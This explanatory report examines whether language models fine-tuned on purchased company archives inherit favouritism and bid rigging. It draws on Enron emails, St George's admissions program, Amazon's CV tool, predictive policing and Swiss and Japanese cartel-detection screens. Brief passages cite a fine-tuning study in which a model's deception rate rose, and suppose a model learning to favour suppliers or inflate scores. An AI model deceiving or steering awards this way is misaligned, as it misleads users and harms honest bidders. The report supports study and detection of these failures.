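# Do AI Models Trained on Institutional Records Copy Corruption and Collusion?

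## What institutional archives contain and why a model might copy their faults

An institutional archive is the stored record of an organisation's work and decisions, including its emails, bids, scoring sheets and contract awards. AI developers now buy such archives to teach their models how office work gets done, and an organisation can also train a model on its own files. Some of the people who wrote those files rigged bids or steered contracts to suppliers they liked. A model that learns purchasing or bidding from these files might learn to do the same, though there is little direct evidence on whether this happens.

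The market for these records is young, and most of the early coverage goes back to one Forbes article, *AI's New Training Data* (16 April 2026). When Shanna Johnson closed cielo24, the transcription and captioning company she ran, she sold thirteen years of its Slack messages, emails and Jira task-tracking tickets as AI training data. SimpleClosure, a startup that helps other startups shut down, brokered the sale, and cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

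Other outlets took their numbers from the same article. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports nearly 100 SimpleClosure deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company, and Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* adds that founders recovered over $1 million in all. These figures are only roughly consistent. A hundred deals for a little over $1 million would average close to $10,000, the bottom of the range, while cielo24's one sale was above the top. Not all the deals were for messages. heise online's *Lucrative internal data* notes that the price range also covers source code, and when SimpleClosure launched its sales platform, it offered source code immediately but described workspace data as still "in beta".

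The trade has grown a good deal since April. By October, SimpleClosure's platform had handled over 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder in that account got roughly $25,000 for a code base and expected about $15,000 more for the company's documents and messages, one of the few prices for workplace records alone. Brokers have also begun offering companies $350,000 to $1.8 million for their internal files (Newsroom America, *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs*, 2026). The data company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data in twelve months (Constantin, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, 2026).

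In the largest known sale, Google agreed to pay $10 million for the records of Spirit Airlines, a US carrier that shut down in May 2026, and a bankruptcy judge approved the purchase in November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Lawmakers in Washington state are pushing a bill that would ban such sales even after the seller has removed people's identities (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*).

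### Three archives and the misconduct each can hold

A buyer shows favouritism when they prefer a supplier for reasons other than the merit of its offer. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), a study of how models judge moral dilemmas, includes an example in which an officer awards a contract to a friend's company even though its bid is slightly more expensive and technically slightly weaker than the leading competitor's.

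Collusion is coordination among firms that should compete, which raises prices or divides customers. Bid rigging is collusion in a tender, where a buyer invites competing offers for a contract but the bidders agree in advance who will win. Favouritism requires someone on the buyer's side to take part, whereas bid rigging can happen without the buyer knowing. So the chance of finding either one in an archive depends on whose archive it is.

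A bidder's archive holds cost estimates, the bids built on them and sometimes emails with rivals, so it contains the fullest evidence of bid rigging. Suppose a firm estimates that a job will cost it 1 million, would normally bid 1.1 million, and bids 1.4 million because it is a rival's turn to win. This is a cover bid, which is meant to lose and to make the rigged tender look competitive. The arrangement is plain to anyone who can compare the bid with the estimate and the email, whereas the bid alone shows only a high price. A model trained on all three could learn to associate a message from a rival with a bid far above cost.

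A buyer's archive holds specifications, scores and awards, so it is where one would expect to find favouritism. An officer can write a specification that only one product meets, or give a favoured firm a generous mark for "quality". Rigged bids look like ordinary ones in this archive, because the buyer files them without ever learning that the bidders agreed the prices beforehand. A model trained on those files would have no reason to treat the inflated prices as anything but the going rate.

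The archive of an overseer, such as an audit office or a competition authority, consists of complaints, audits and rulings. Both corruption and collusion can appear in it, usually with a description and a verdict, which makes it the most useful of these archives for teaching a model what misconduct looks like. But it covers only the cases that somebody reported or caught, and it can contain the overseer's own faults. If complaints against well-connected firms always ended in "no further action", a model would learn to predict that outcome for them.

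Real archives contain several kinds of records. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) lists financial databases and audits in the sale alongside the chats and emails. The flight attendants' union objected to the sale on privacy grounds, and Google later agreed to leave out several kinds of sensitive files, including safety and disciplinary records. The exclusion makes sense for privacy, but it may also remove some of the evidence of what the company punished, while the emails in which people did those things can remain.

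### The imitation argument

Why expect a model to copy any of this? The argument starts from what training rewards. A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific set of examples. In its usual form each example pairs an input x (two offers, say) with a recorded output y (the name of the winner). *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) sets out the standard objective, which is to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the output given the input:

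penalty = −log P(y | x)

The penalty is zero if the model gave the recorded output, y, a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. The formula has no term for whether y was the right decision. In an archive of contract awards, the "ground truth", as y is usually called, is only a record of the choice somebody made.

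Now take 1,000 pairs of offers, each with one from firm A and one from firm B, and suppose that the two offers in every pair are equally good. Firm A won 800 times. If the model gives A the probability p in each pair, its total penalty is

−800 log p − 200 log(1 − p)

and this is smallest at p = 0.8. With natural logarithms the penalty there is about 500. An impartial model, with p = 0.5, would have a penalty of about 693. So training moves the model away from impartiality, and by the measure that training uses, the biased model is the better one.

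The model's user still has to turn the probability into a decision. If the software picks each winner at random in proportion to the probabilities, A will win about 800 of the next 1,000 equal pairs, which reproduces the old bias. If it always picks the likelier winner, A will win all 1,000, and the bias will be stronger than in the archive, where Firm B won one contract in five.

"Inheritance" here means reproducing a decision pattern from the training records. The example is a calculation of what an ideal learner would do with the data, not an observation. However, experimenters have induced a preference for a supplier in real models.

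If a fair coin had decided each pair, A would have won about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so chance can't explain 800 wins. But the offers may not have been equally good. A may have won because it delivers on time, which the purchasing officers knew but never entered in the scoring sheet. A model that preferred A would then be copying sound judgement. A's win rate would be 80% in either case, so an analyst with a real archive has to establish that the offers were equally good before calling the pattern favouritism.

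The argument also applies more directly to some uses of an archive than to others. Some buyers want workplace records to build "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated offices in which AI agents practise tasks. An agent learns from whatever its grader rewards, so it would inherit old decisions only to the extent that the gym's builders treated those decisions as the correct answers. According to Newsroom America's account of the startup trade, no company has released tests that compare training on real workplace data with the alternatives, so there is little evidence of how well any of this works.

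### Why inheritance might fail

Developers put most models through safety training before anyone fine-tunes them on an archive, and some of that training may survive. A model might well refuse to draft a cover bid if the request made the purpose obvious. Safety training is less likely to prevent favouritism, because each award to firm A looks like a harmless choice between two decent offers.

There is also evidence that bad examples can weaken earlier training. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) fine-tuned a version of the open model Llama 3.1 that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The model's deception rate was 34.5% after fine-tuning on severely incorrect medical answers, compared with 22.2% after fine-tuning on normal ones. This is a case of emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Medical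 advice is very different from contract awards, so the result is relevant to how durable safety training is but provides little evidence about purchasing.

Corrupt cases may be too rare to matter. Suppose officers fixed 10 of 1,000 awards for firm A and decided the other 990 fairly. A would win about half of those, or about 505 awards in total, and a model that had only the firms' names to go on would put A's chances at 50.5%, a bias too small to notice or matter. But the fixed awards could have more influence if they share a feature, such as one officer's signature or an odd clause in the specification. A model could then learn to treat the firms equally in general but choose A whenever that feature appears. Whether ten examples are enough to teach it that is an empirical question that the formula doesn't settle.

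Even a small share of bad data may do harm. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports a finding by Hu and colleagues that misaligned samples making up 1% of the training data were enough to cut a model's honest behaviour by over 20%. The study measured general honesty and did not involve suppliers. Selecting records for training could also make unusual cases more common there than they were in the office. Constantin, describing micro1's purchases, quotes the phrase "exceptions that require judgment", and a discretionary award to a weaker bidder is one such exception.

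Removing names cures the problem only if nothing else in a bid identifies the supplier. In the 1,000 pairs, if the offers are equal in every respect and the names are gone, a model cannot tell A from B, and its best prediction is 50%. Real bids contain many other clues, such as an address, a product code or a house style of writing, and a model can use any of them as a stand-in for the name. The current trade also removes names for a different purpose, since the Spirit terms that Smalley describes protect the identities of employees, not suppliers.

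Some collusive deals are never written down. If two contractors agree over lunch to divide up a region's roadworks, no archive contains the conversation, so a model can't learn from the records how to arrange such a deal. But the bidder's files contain the inflated bids, and the buyer's files contain the awards. A model trained on these files could still learn to reproduce the results of the collusion, which may be recorded in full without any sign that something was wrong.

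### The Enron emails

The best-known archive of a firm that committed fraud comes from Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt after its widespread accounting fraud came to light. In 2002, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, investigated Enron and other energy marketers for suspected manipulation of the Californian market during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. It reviewed memos, sales reports, recorded conversations and emails, then put the material in the public domain. *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron* (Hemminger, 2005) calls this move unusual.

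FERC released Enron's emails on 26 March 2003 (FERC, 2004). Enron soon asked a federal appeals court to order the emails taken off FERC's website for at least ten days so that certain information could be removed, and FERC announced that it would take them down until 24 April (FERC, 2003). *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2026) puts the original release at about 1.5 million emails. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later acquired the collection, and a curated version of about 500,000 emails became the standard one. Carnegie Mellon University distributes the current edition, from 2015.

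Models have trained on these emails for years. The Pythia models, a family of open research models, were trained on a large text collection that contains multiple copies of the Enron corpus. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) used 10,000 of the emails to test how much of the text such models can reproduce. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) fine-tuned a model called LLaDA-8B on the emails. Over five passes through the data, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell from around 9.5 to 4.5. When the researchers tried to extract personal details from the fine-tuned model, between 18% and 35% of the output was correct, compared with almost none before fine-tuning.

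These numbers support the first half of the imitation argument. Fine-tuning on an archive makes a model better at predicting that archive, and the model retains specifics from it. *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* (2024) is consistent with this. It fine-tuned a model on the Enron emails and then withheld the model so that no one could use it to impersonate the senders. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) also concerns private information.

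No published study appears to have tested whether training on the Enron emails makes a model more willing to deceive, manipulate a market or hide a loss. Studying the Pythia models alone can't answer the question, because the emails were a tiny part of their training data and any effect would be hard to separate from that of the rest.

The corpus would also be awkward to use as a test. Enron's known offences were accounting fraud and market manipulation, so the emails at best loosely resemble records of bid rigging. McKechnie and colleagues found that many of them are lists of prices or one-word replies. The labels in their collection mark personal content rather than misconduct, so an experimenter would first have to identify which messages were part of the fraud.

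The experiment would also need another copy of the model, fine-tuned on the emails of a firm without Enron's history. A comparison with only the base model, before any fine-tuning, could not show whether a change came from Enron's fraud or from training on half a million office emails. One candidate for the second archive is the Avocado collection, the emails of a defunct technology company, which costs about $1,500.

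## Past systems that copied an institution's biased decisions

Organisations were building software from their past decisions decades before AI developers began buying office emails. The best-known cases involved discrimination rather than bribery or bid rigging, but they are closer to a purchasing model than the Enron emails are, because some of the developers set out to automate a choice that staff had been making.

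### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's in London, decided that reading application forms took too long. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the form alone and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed, so the first screening largely determined who got in. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened the forms and wrote a program to mimic them, as IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts. He hoped it would also be more consistent than they were.

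Franglen adjusted the program until its results matched the selectors'. By 1979 its scores had a "90-95% correlation" with the selection panel's gradings, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the panel, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The program also matched the panel's prejudices. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. A non-European name could count 15 points against an applicant, and being a woman counted three points against her on average. The editorial estimates that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or race.

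Staff had several chances to stop this. Collier (2020) writes in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, warned that the program discriminated, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. Two years later Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, passed an office where Evans was entering applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as a white man, and the program returned a score of 19. When Evans changed only the sex and race, making the applicant a black woman, the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans explained that the white man would get an interview and the black woman would not.

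The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports, although Spectrum describes them as deductions from the score. A single applicant was enough for a convincing test because the program applied fixed rules. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so the modern equivalent for purchasing, which swaps the suppliers' names on the same offers, needs many more comparisons.

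Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. In February 1988 the commission found that the school had practised racial and sexual discrimination. Other universities were discriminating too, but St George's had written its discrimination into a program that investigators could inspect. The school's overall figures would not have revealed the discrimination, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. *A Blot on the Profession* points out that such percentages mean little without the proportion among applicants. The commission recommended adding a question about race to the application form to make that comparison possible.

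The agreement rate should not have reassured anyone. Imagine a second version of the program, without the penalties for sex and race. It gives interviews to 60 people whom the original turned away, and if the number of interviews stays the same, 60 others lose theirs. That changes 120 of 2,000 decisions, or 6%. Suppose the original agreed with the panel on 93% of decisions, including all of those 120. The fairer version would then agree on only 87%, and anyone who chose between the two by their agreement with the panel would pick the biased one. (The real figure may not be a share of matching decisions, since the editorial calls it a correlation.)

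Collier wrote his account because the school seemed to have forgotten the episode. The school's successor, City St George's, scheduled a public conversation with him in October 2026 about the case.

### Amazon's CV-ranking tool

Amazon's recruiting tool learned a bias against women from past CVs, without anyone having to write a rule. Dastin (2018) described the tool for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous people who knew the project. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's",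 as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms. But the models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Neutralising "women's" would not in itself change the weight on "executed", and Dastin doesn't say whether anyone measured this preference after the edits.

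A word like this is a proxy, a feature that stands in for another one. Suppose that four out of five CVs came from men, and that "executed" appeared on men's CVs twice as often as on women's. Seeing the word would double the odds that a CV is a man's, from 4:1 to 8:1. Five such words would raise the odds to 128:1 if they occur independently of one another. If men did better in the records, training will give higher weights to the words that men use more often, even if the model never infers anyone's sex. Amazon's models recognised some 50,000 terms, so the engineers could neutralise the obvious ones and still leave plenty of information about sex.

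It is less clear that the tool copied anyone's decisions. Dastin reports that the models looked for patterns in submitted CVs, but doesn't specify what Amazon trained them to predict. If they were trained to predict whom recruiters had hired, they may have learned the recruiters' preferences. If they were trained to predict resemblance to past applicants, they could have come to favour men even if every recruiter had been fair, because most of the CVs came from men. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a tool of the second kind and considers it "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. Similarly, a purchasing model could give high marks to a firm that submitted most of the old bids because its bids look typical, even if no officer had favoured it.

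The tool also often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is good evidence that the prototype was biased, but we don't know whether any particular woman missed out on a job because of it.

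### Police forecasts built on tainted records

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved, mostly from past police records. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 US jurisdictions where police had developed or used such software around the time that official investigations or court-supervised settlements documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the software. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

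Tainted records may have been available to a system without being used, and even their use would not prove that the forecasts were biased. The study acknowledges that police secrecy often made it difficult "to draw a straight line" from the bad data to the software. So it is stronger evidence that these systems were exposed to tainted records than that their forecasts were biased.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List comes closest to demonstrating that a system copied an institution's biased decisions. Police used it to score people on their risk of being involved in a shooting or homicide, as victim or offender. Several of the inputs were arrest records, and the US Department of Justice had found that Chicago officers filed false reports, some of which led to false arrests. When the city released the data in 2017, the list covered 398,684 people, and 56% of the city's Black men under thirty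 had a score. This is consistent with biased arrests, but the list also scored people on how often they had been shot or assaulted, so one can't tell from the 56% alone how much of the pattern came from police misconduct.

The evidence for the other cases is weaker. In New Orleans, a system from the data-mining firm Palantir used the police department's records, and city documents described the people it identified as overwhelmingly young, Black and male, the same group that the police had disproportionately targeted. Richardson and colleagues accept that there could be other explanations. In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court had found that the sheriff's office was stopping Latino drivers unconstitutionally. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that the office had forecasting software of its own, but some neighbouring police departments did, and they shared a data platform with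 the sheriff. Nobody has confirmed that the sheriff's records reached the software, but one institution's misconduct could end up in another's model through shared databases or sales of archives.

Some vendors tried to leave out the worst data. PredPol, for example, excluded drug offences and traffic citations, where officers have a lot of discretion. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers also use discretion when they decide what to investigate and what to record as a crime, and that when misconduct is widespread, one can't assume the rest of a department's data is clean. Other researchers, including Jeffrey Brantingham, think analysts should try to detect and correct the bias before they reject the data. The two sides disagree partly about whether anyone has an independent measure of crime to correct the records against.

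Police records can also misstate what happened. The selectors at St George's made unfair decisions, but the forms they used apparently described the applicants accurately. The Los Angeles police, however, misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. There is no evidence that this data entered a forecasting system, but a model trained on it would have learned false information about those crimes.

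### Applying these cases to purchasing

If a vendor tests a purchasing model on old tenders and reports that it picks the recorded winner 95% of the time, that figure measures how well the model imitates the buyer, as at St George's. Holding back some of the tenders for the test, as is standard, doesn't help if the same officers favoured the same firm in those too. To find out whether the model is fair, someone has to judge the offers again without relying on the old awards.

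Removing the suppliers' names may do little if even one other clue to their identity remains. In the earlier example, firm A won 800 of 1,000 pairs of equal bids against firm B. Suppose that a stock phrase appears in 90% of A's bids and 10% of B's, independently, and that the buyer never cared about the phrase. Exactly one bid will contain the phrase in about 820 pairs, and that bid will be A's in about 810 of them. A model trained on the pairs without names would give the bid with the phrase a 79% chance of winning. If the software always picks the likelier winner, and tosses a coin when both bids or neither contain the phrase, A will win about 900 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with about 500 under an impartial buyer.

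One could delete the phrase too, but some clues matter to the decision, such as a product code that tells the buyer what is on offer. It would make more sense to hide the names from the model and keep them for the auditor, who can't measure favouritism without knowing which firm made which bid. The commission had a similar reason for wanting race on the application form.

Falsified records are harder to deal with. If an officer raised a favoured firm's quality mark from 6 to 9, that firm has the best score in the archive. A model that chooses the firm with the highest mark would appear to follow the rules, and a model trained to give marks could learn to inflate them. An auditor would have to check the marks against the offers to find the problem.

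The analogy to language models is limited. Franglen's program and Amazon's models only scored applicants, and everything they had learned about the task came from the institution's own history. A language model learns from a vast amount of other text before anyone trains it on tenders. That general training might weaken what the model learns from a corrupt archive, or give it other preferences. Fine-tuning also doesn't produce a list of rules that an investigator could read, as the commission could at St George's.

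Bribery also leaves a different trace from discrimination. Prejudice against women affects a large group in every round of applications, but a bribe may affect only a few contracts, and the payment is unlikely to be in the file. Long-standing favouritism towards one firm is more like the discrimination cases, particularly if the firm's name turns up year after year. Those cases offer hardly any precedent for bid rigging, because each concerns how a single institution treated people, whereas a cartel's pattern lies in how several firms' bids relate to one another.

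## Construction cartels in Switzerland and Japan, and the tests that expose them

The road-building cartel in Ticino, a canton in southern Switzerland, is one of the best-documented examples of how rigged bids relate to one another. Road builders there had colluded since the 1950s, but their discipline broke down in the mid-1990s, and by 1998 they were in a price war that threatened some of them with bankruptcy. At the end of that year they settled on a written agreement, which they called the convention. *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging* (Imhof, 2017) reports that from January 1999 to March 2005 every road-building firm in the canton belonged to the cartel, which rigged every road contract that the public authorities put out to tender.

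### How the Ticino cartel chose winners

The convention required the firms to meet every week. They announced each new public contract, along with any private job worth more than 20,000 francs, and decided who would get it. According to Imhof, the main criterion was which firm had free capacity. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) describes a weekly priority list with the firms that had recently won the most work at the bottom. The two accounts are consistent, since a firm that has just won several contracts has few crews to spare. The members also considered each firm's specialisation and, especially for small jobs, its distance from the site. If they disagreed, the firms not involved in the dispute voted in secret.

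So jobs tended to go to a nearby firm with idle crews, which would often have made the lowest bid in an honest tender too. This makes the cartel hard to spot from the list of winners alone.

The firms then set the price. Each firm involved had to calculate a bid before the meeting. The chosen winner revealed its figure, and the group agreed on what the winner would charge and what the others would bid to cover it. Any firm whose own calculation was lower raised its bid. The convention obliged members to submit a cover bid in every public tender, and to be able to justify it line by line in case the buyer checked.

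The cartel made no side payments, so a firm profited only when its turn came. Control of the asphalt supply also gave the cartel a powerful means of discipline. Hot asphalt has to reach the site within about an hour and a half of mixing, and twelve of the firms jointly owned the two largest mixing plants, which had 80% of the canton's capacity. The convention forbade selling asphalt to outsiders. Since asphalt could make up 50% to 80% of the price of a paving job, a newcomer would have had to build its own plant.

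Local politicians eventually suspected that prices were too high. The Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO) found that road-building prices had kept rising in Ticino in 2002 while they fell in the rest of the country. The cartel reported itself and stopped just before a new law would have exposed it to fines of roughly 30 million francs. Bids then dropped to 25–30% below the estimates of the buyers' own engineers.

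### Two screens and a worked example

A screen is a statistic computed from bids, prices or awards that flags patterns unlikely under honest competition. Two of the most common ones need only the bids in a single tender. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how spread out the bids are:

CV = standard deviation of all bids ÷ mean of all bids

The relative distance (RD) measures how far the winner stands apart from the losers:

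RD = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) ÷ standard deviation of the losing bids

The two tenders below are invented, with bids in millions of francs. The standard deviations use the sample formula, which divides by the number of bids minus one.

| Tender | Bids | Mean | CV | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out bids | 1.00, 1.06, 1.15, 1.22 | 1.108 | 8.8% | 0.75 |
| Protected winner | 1.00, 1.05, 1.06, 1.07 | 1.045 | 3.0% | 5.0 |

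The lowest bid is the same in both tenders, and the gap between the lowest and second-lowest bids is slightly smaller in the tender with a protected winner. But the three losing bids in that tender are within 20,000 francs of one another, so the 50,000-franc gap is large by comparison.

Imhof gives a reason for each part of this pattern. The bids are close together because the cartel's agreement sets a minimum and the buyer's idea of a plausible price sets a maximum. The losers don't want to look too expensive, but they also have to stay clear of the winner, because the buyer might otherwise choose one of them for its references or quality. Wallimann and colleagues report that in See-Gaster, another Swiss region with a road-building cartel, the losers generally bid at least 2–3% more than the winner.

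In Ticino, the median CV was 3.1% under the cartel and 8.1% afterwards. Imhof also had data from before the convention. In 1998, the year of the price war, the CV was statistically indistinguishable from its level after the cartel collapsed. Some other change around 2005, such as the new law, could explain why the CV rose when the convention ended, but not why it fell when the convention began, and it is hard to explain both without the cartel.

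### Teaching a computer to recognise a rigged tender

Screens require a cut-off, which an algorithm can find. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, used 584 tenders with 3,799 bids from four Swiss construction cartels. The cartel was active in 299 of the tenders, and the other 285 took place after it had collapsed or an investigation had begun. They computed ten predictors for each tender, most of them screens. They then trained the algorithms on a random three-quarters of the tenders and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times.

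Huber and Imhof's two methods each classified about 84% of the test tenders correctly. The lasso, a penalised regression, wrongly flagged 18% of the competitive tenders and missed 14% of the rigged ones. An average of several other algorithms wrongly flagged 15% and missed 17%. The CV and a screen closely related to the RD were the most useful predictors, but removing both barely reduced accuracy because other screens contained much of the same information.

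Half of these tenders were rigged, which is presumably far more than in an ordinary market. If only 50 of 1,000 tenders were rigged and the lasso's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 43 of the 50 but also flag 171 of the 950 honest tenders, so four flags in five would be false alarms. An authority can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher predicted probability of collusion before it flags a tender. When Huber and Imhof raised the threshold from 50% to 70%, the share of honest tenders flagged fell to about 10%, but the methods missed about 30% of the rigged ones. In this hypothetical market, that would mean 35 correct flags and 95 false ones.

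For this reason, Huber and Imhof treat a flag as the start of an inquiry. They recommend checking whether the same firms or the same region keep turning up among the flagged tenders. This check helps if the errors are random, but it helps less in an honest market where bids always cluster, perhaps because every firm buys its materials from the same supplier at the same price.

The four cartels were also unusually easy to detect, because every bidder in the rigged tenders belonged to the cartel. If an honest outsider joins the tender with the protected winner and bids 1.20, the CV rises from 3.0% to 6.9% and the RD falls from 5.0 to 0.71. The tender now looks competitive, although the cartel's bids haven't changed and it still wins.

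Wallimann and colleagues measured this problem, starting with an earlier rule that flags a tender if its CV is below 6% and its RD is above 1. The rule caught 85% of the rigged tenders in the Ticino data, but only 48% after they added one simulated competitive bid to each, and 15% after they added five. It did no better when the outside bids were real. In tenders from See-Gaster and the canton of Graubünden in which a cartel had faced outsiders, it caught between 9% and 15% of the rigged ones.

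Their solution is to compute the screens for every possible group of three or four bids in a tender and give the algorithm each screen's minimum, maximum, mean and median across the groups. In the example with the outsider, one of the five groups of four bids contains only the cartel's bids, so its CV is again 3.0% and its RD 5.0. Methods that included these group statistics correctly classified up to 84% of the real tenders with outsiders, compared with up to 77% for screens on whole tenders. But accuracy still depended on the number of outsiders, and the best version got only 67% right when the sample included tenders with as few as two cartel members.

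Part of the reason may be that the cartels behaved differently when they faced outside bidders. In See-Gaster, the members sometimes decided to compete for a contract because too many outsiders were interested in it. Such a tender falls in the cartel period, so it may be labeled as rigged in the data even though the bids were honest.

### Whether a detector works in a new market

An authority that suspects a cartel usually has no confirmed cases from the same market to train a detector on, so it needs one that works on markets it wasn't trained on. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) tested whether detectors can do this in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, using four markets in Switzerland and four in Okinawa, in southern Japan, where the Japan Fair Trade Commission investigated a construction cartel in 2005.

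Their detector treats each tender as a point in a network and links tenders that have many bidders in common. If firms A, B, C and D bid in one tender and A, B, C and E in another, three of the five firms appear in both, which gives a similarity of 0.6. The detector computes the usual screens for each tender and then blends in the screens of linked tenders, giving more weight to those that are similar and close in time, so a single odd tender matters less if the same firms follow a clear pattern in the others.

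They trained the detector on seven markets, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for each market. The average accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 76.3% for a method that used the screens without the network. When they added markets in Brazil, Finland and Sweden, the average across all eleven fell to 84.4%. Accuracy was lowest in the three added markets, at 69% in Brazil, 73% in Finland and 71% in Sweden.

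These averages are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried dozens of settings for the network and reported in detail the one that did best on the held-out markets. In the eight-market test, other settings gave averages as low as 78%. An authority entering a new market has no correct answers to help it choose the settings, so it should expect something closer to the study's general range of 80–90%.

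An average also hides how the detector's errors differ from market to market. The table lists its errors in six markets that were not in its training data.

| Market | Honest tenders flagged | Rigged tenders missed |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss market B, road construction | 1% | 7% |
| Finland, road construction | 32% | 18% |
| Sweden, road construction | 28% | 29% |
| Brazil, oil infrastructure | 22% | 50% |
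| Ohio, school milk | 27% | 78% |
| California, road construction | 6% | no known cartel |

In Ohio, the detector flagged a larger share of the honest tenders than of the rigged ones. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two groups, was 47.6%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. More than three-quarters of the milk tenders in the data had only three bids, which provide little information about spread. Cartel members also tended to bid high or not at all when another member already supplied a school district, and none of these screens can detect a bid that was never submitted.

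Some of the detector's apparent errors may come from wrong labels. The Japanese authority established collusion only for the most valuable class of Okinawan contracts. The researchers labeled tenders from before the investigation in the other three markets as rigged because earlier research suggested it. In the eight-market test, the detector flagged 36 of the 143 tenders labeled competitive in the market for the smallest contracts. Imhof and colleagues think firms there may have kept colluding after the investigation. If so, some of those flags were correct, though the number is unknown.

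Two related studies found a similar drop in accuracy across borders. Huber and Imhof (2021), in *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging*, plotted each firm's bids against those of its rivals and trained an image-recognition network on the plots. When trained and tested in the same country, either Switzerland or Japan, the network was right about 90% of the time. Accuracy was 85–86% when it was trained on Japanese plots and tested on Swiss ones, and 79% the other way round. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, analysed groups of three firms in Switzerland, Japan and Italy. They found that typical values of the screens differed a lot between countries, though collusion moved them in the same direction. They suggest looking for a large change within a market, such as a halving of the CV, instead of using one cut-off everywhere.

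David Imhof, who works for COMCO, is an author of all the detection studies described so far, and the studies draw on overlapping Swiss data. In an outside check, Aaltio, Buri and colleagues (2023) applied the 2019 method to two Nordic asphalt cartels. It predicted a significantly higher probability of collusion for the cartel period in only one of them. Another method, from a team led by Clark, correctly rejected competitive bidding in both.

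### Bids that competing firms would not make

A machine learning model picks up whatever patterns distinguish the rigged tenders in its training data, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. Economists studying Japanese procurement instead work out what a firm that wanted to win would never do, and then look for that behavior. This method doesn't require confirmed cartels as training data.

Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner studied the gap between the winning bid and the next one and found, in Imhof and Wallimann's summary, that winning bids tend to be isolated when bidders collude. This pattern is strange under competition. Suppose a firm wins 100 contracts with bids of 1.00 million, and the next bid is below 1.02 million in only one case. If the firm had bid 1.02 million every time, it would have lost that one contract and earned 20,000 more on each of the other 99, a gain of 1.98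 million. The profit it gave up on the lost contract could not exceed 1 million, even if the work had cost it nothing. An analyst can therefore conclude, without knowing the firm's costs, that it would have earned more by bidding higher.

A competing firm might bid lower than it needs to win once, because it can't see the other bids. If it does so year after year, it is ignoring an easy way to earn more. A cartel has a good reason to keep a gap between the winning bid and the next lowest, because it ensures that the firm the cartel chose wins.

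The Swiss data from Huber and Imhof's 2019 study are consistent with this. The median gap between the two lowest bids was about the same with a cartel (4.0%) as without one (3.5%), but the cartels had fewer very close contests. The gaps varied half as much under the cartels, and the smallest was 0.43%, compared with 0.03% under competition.

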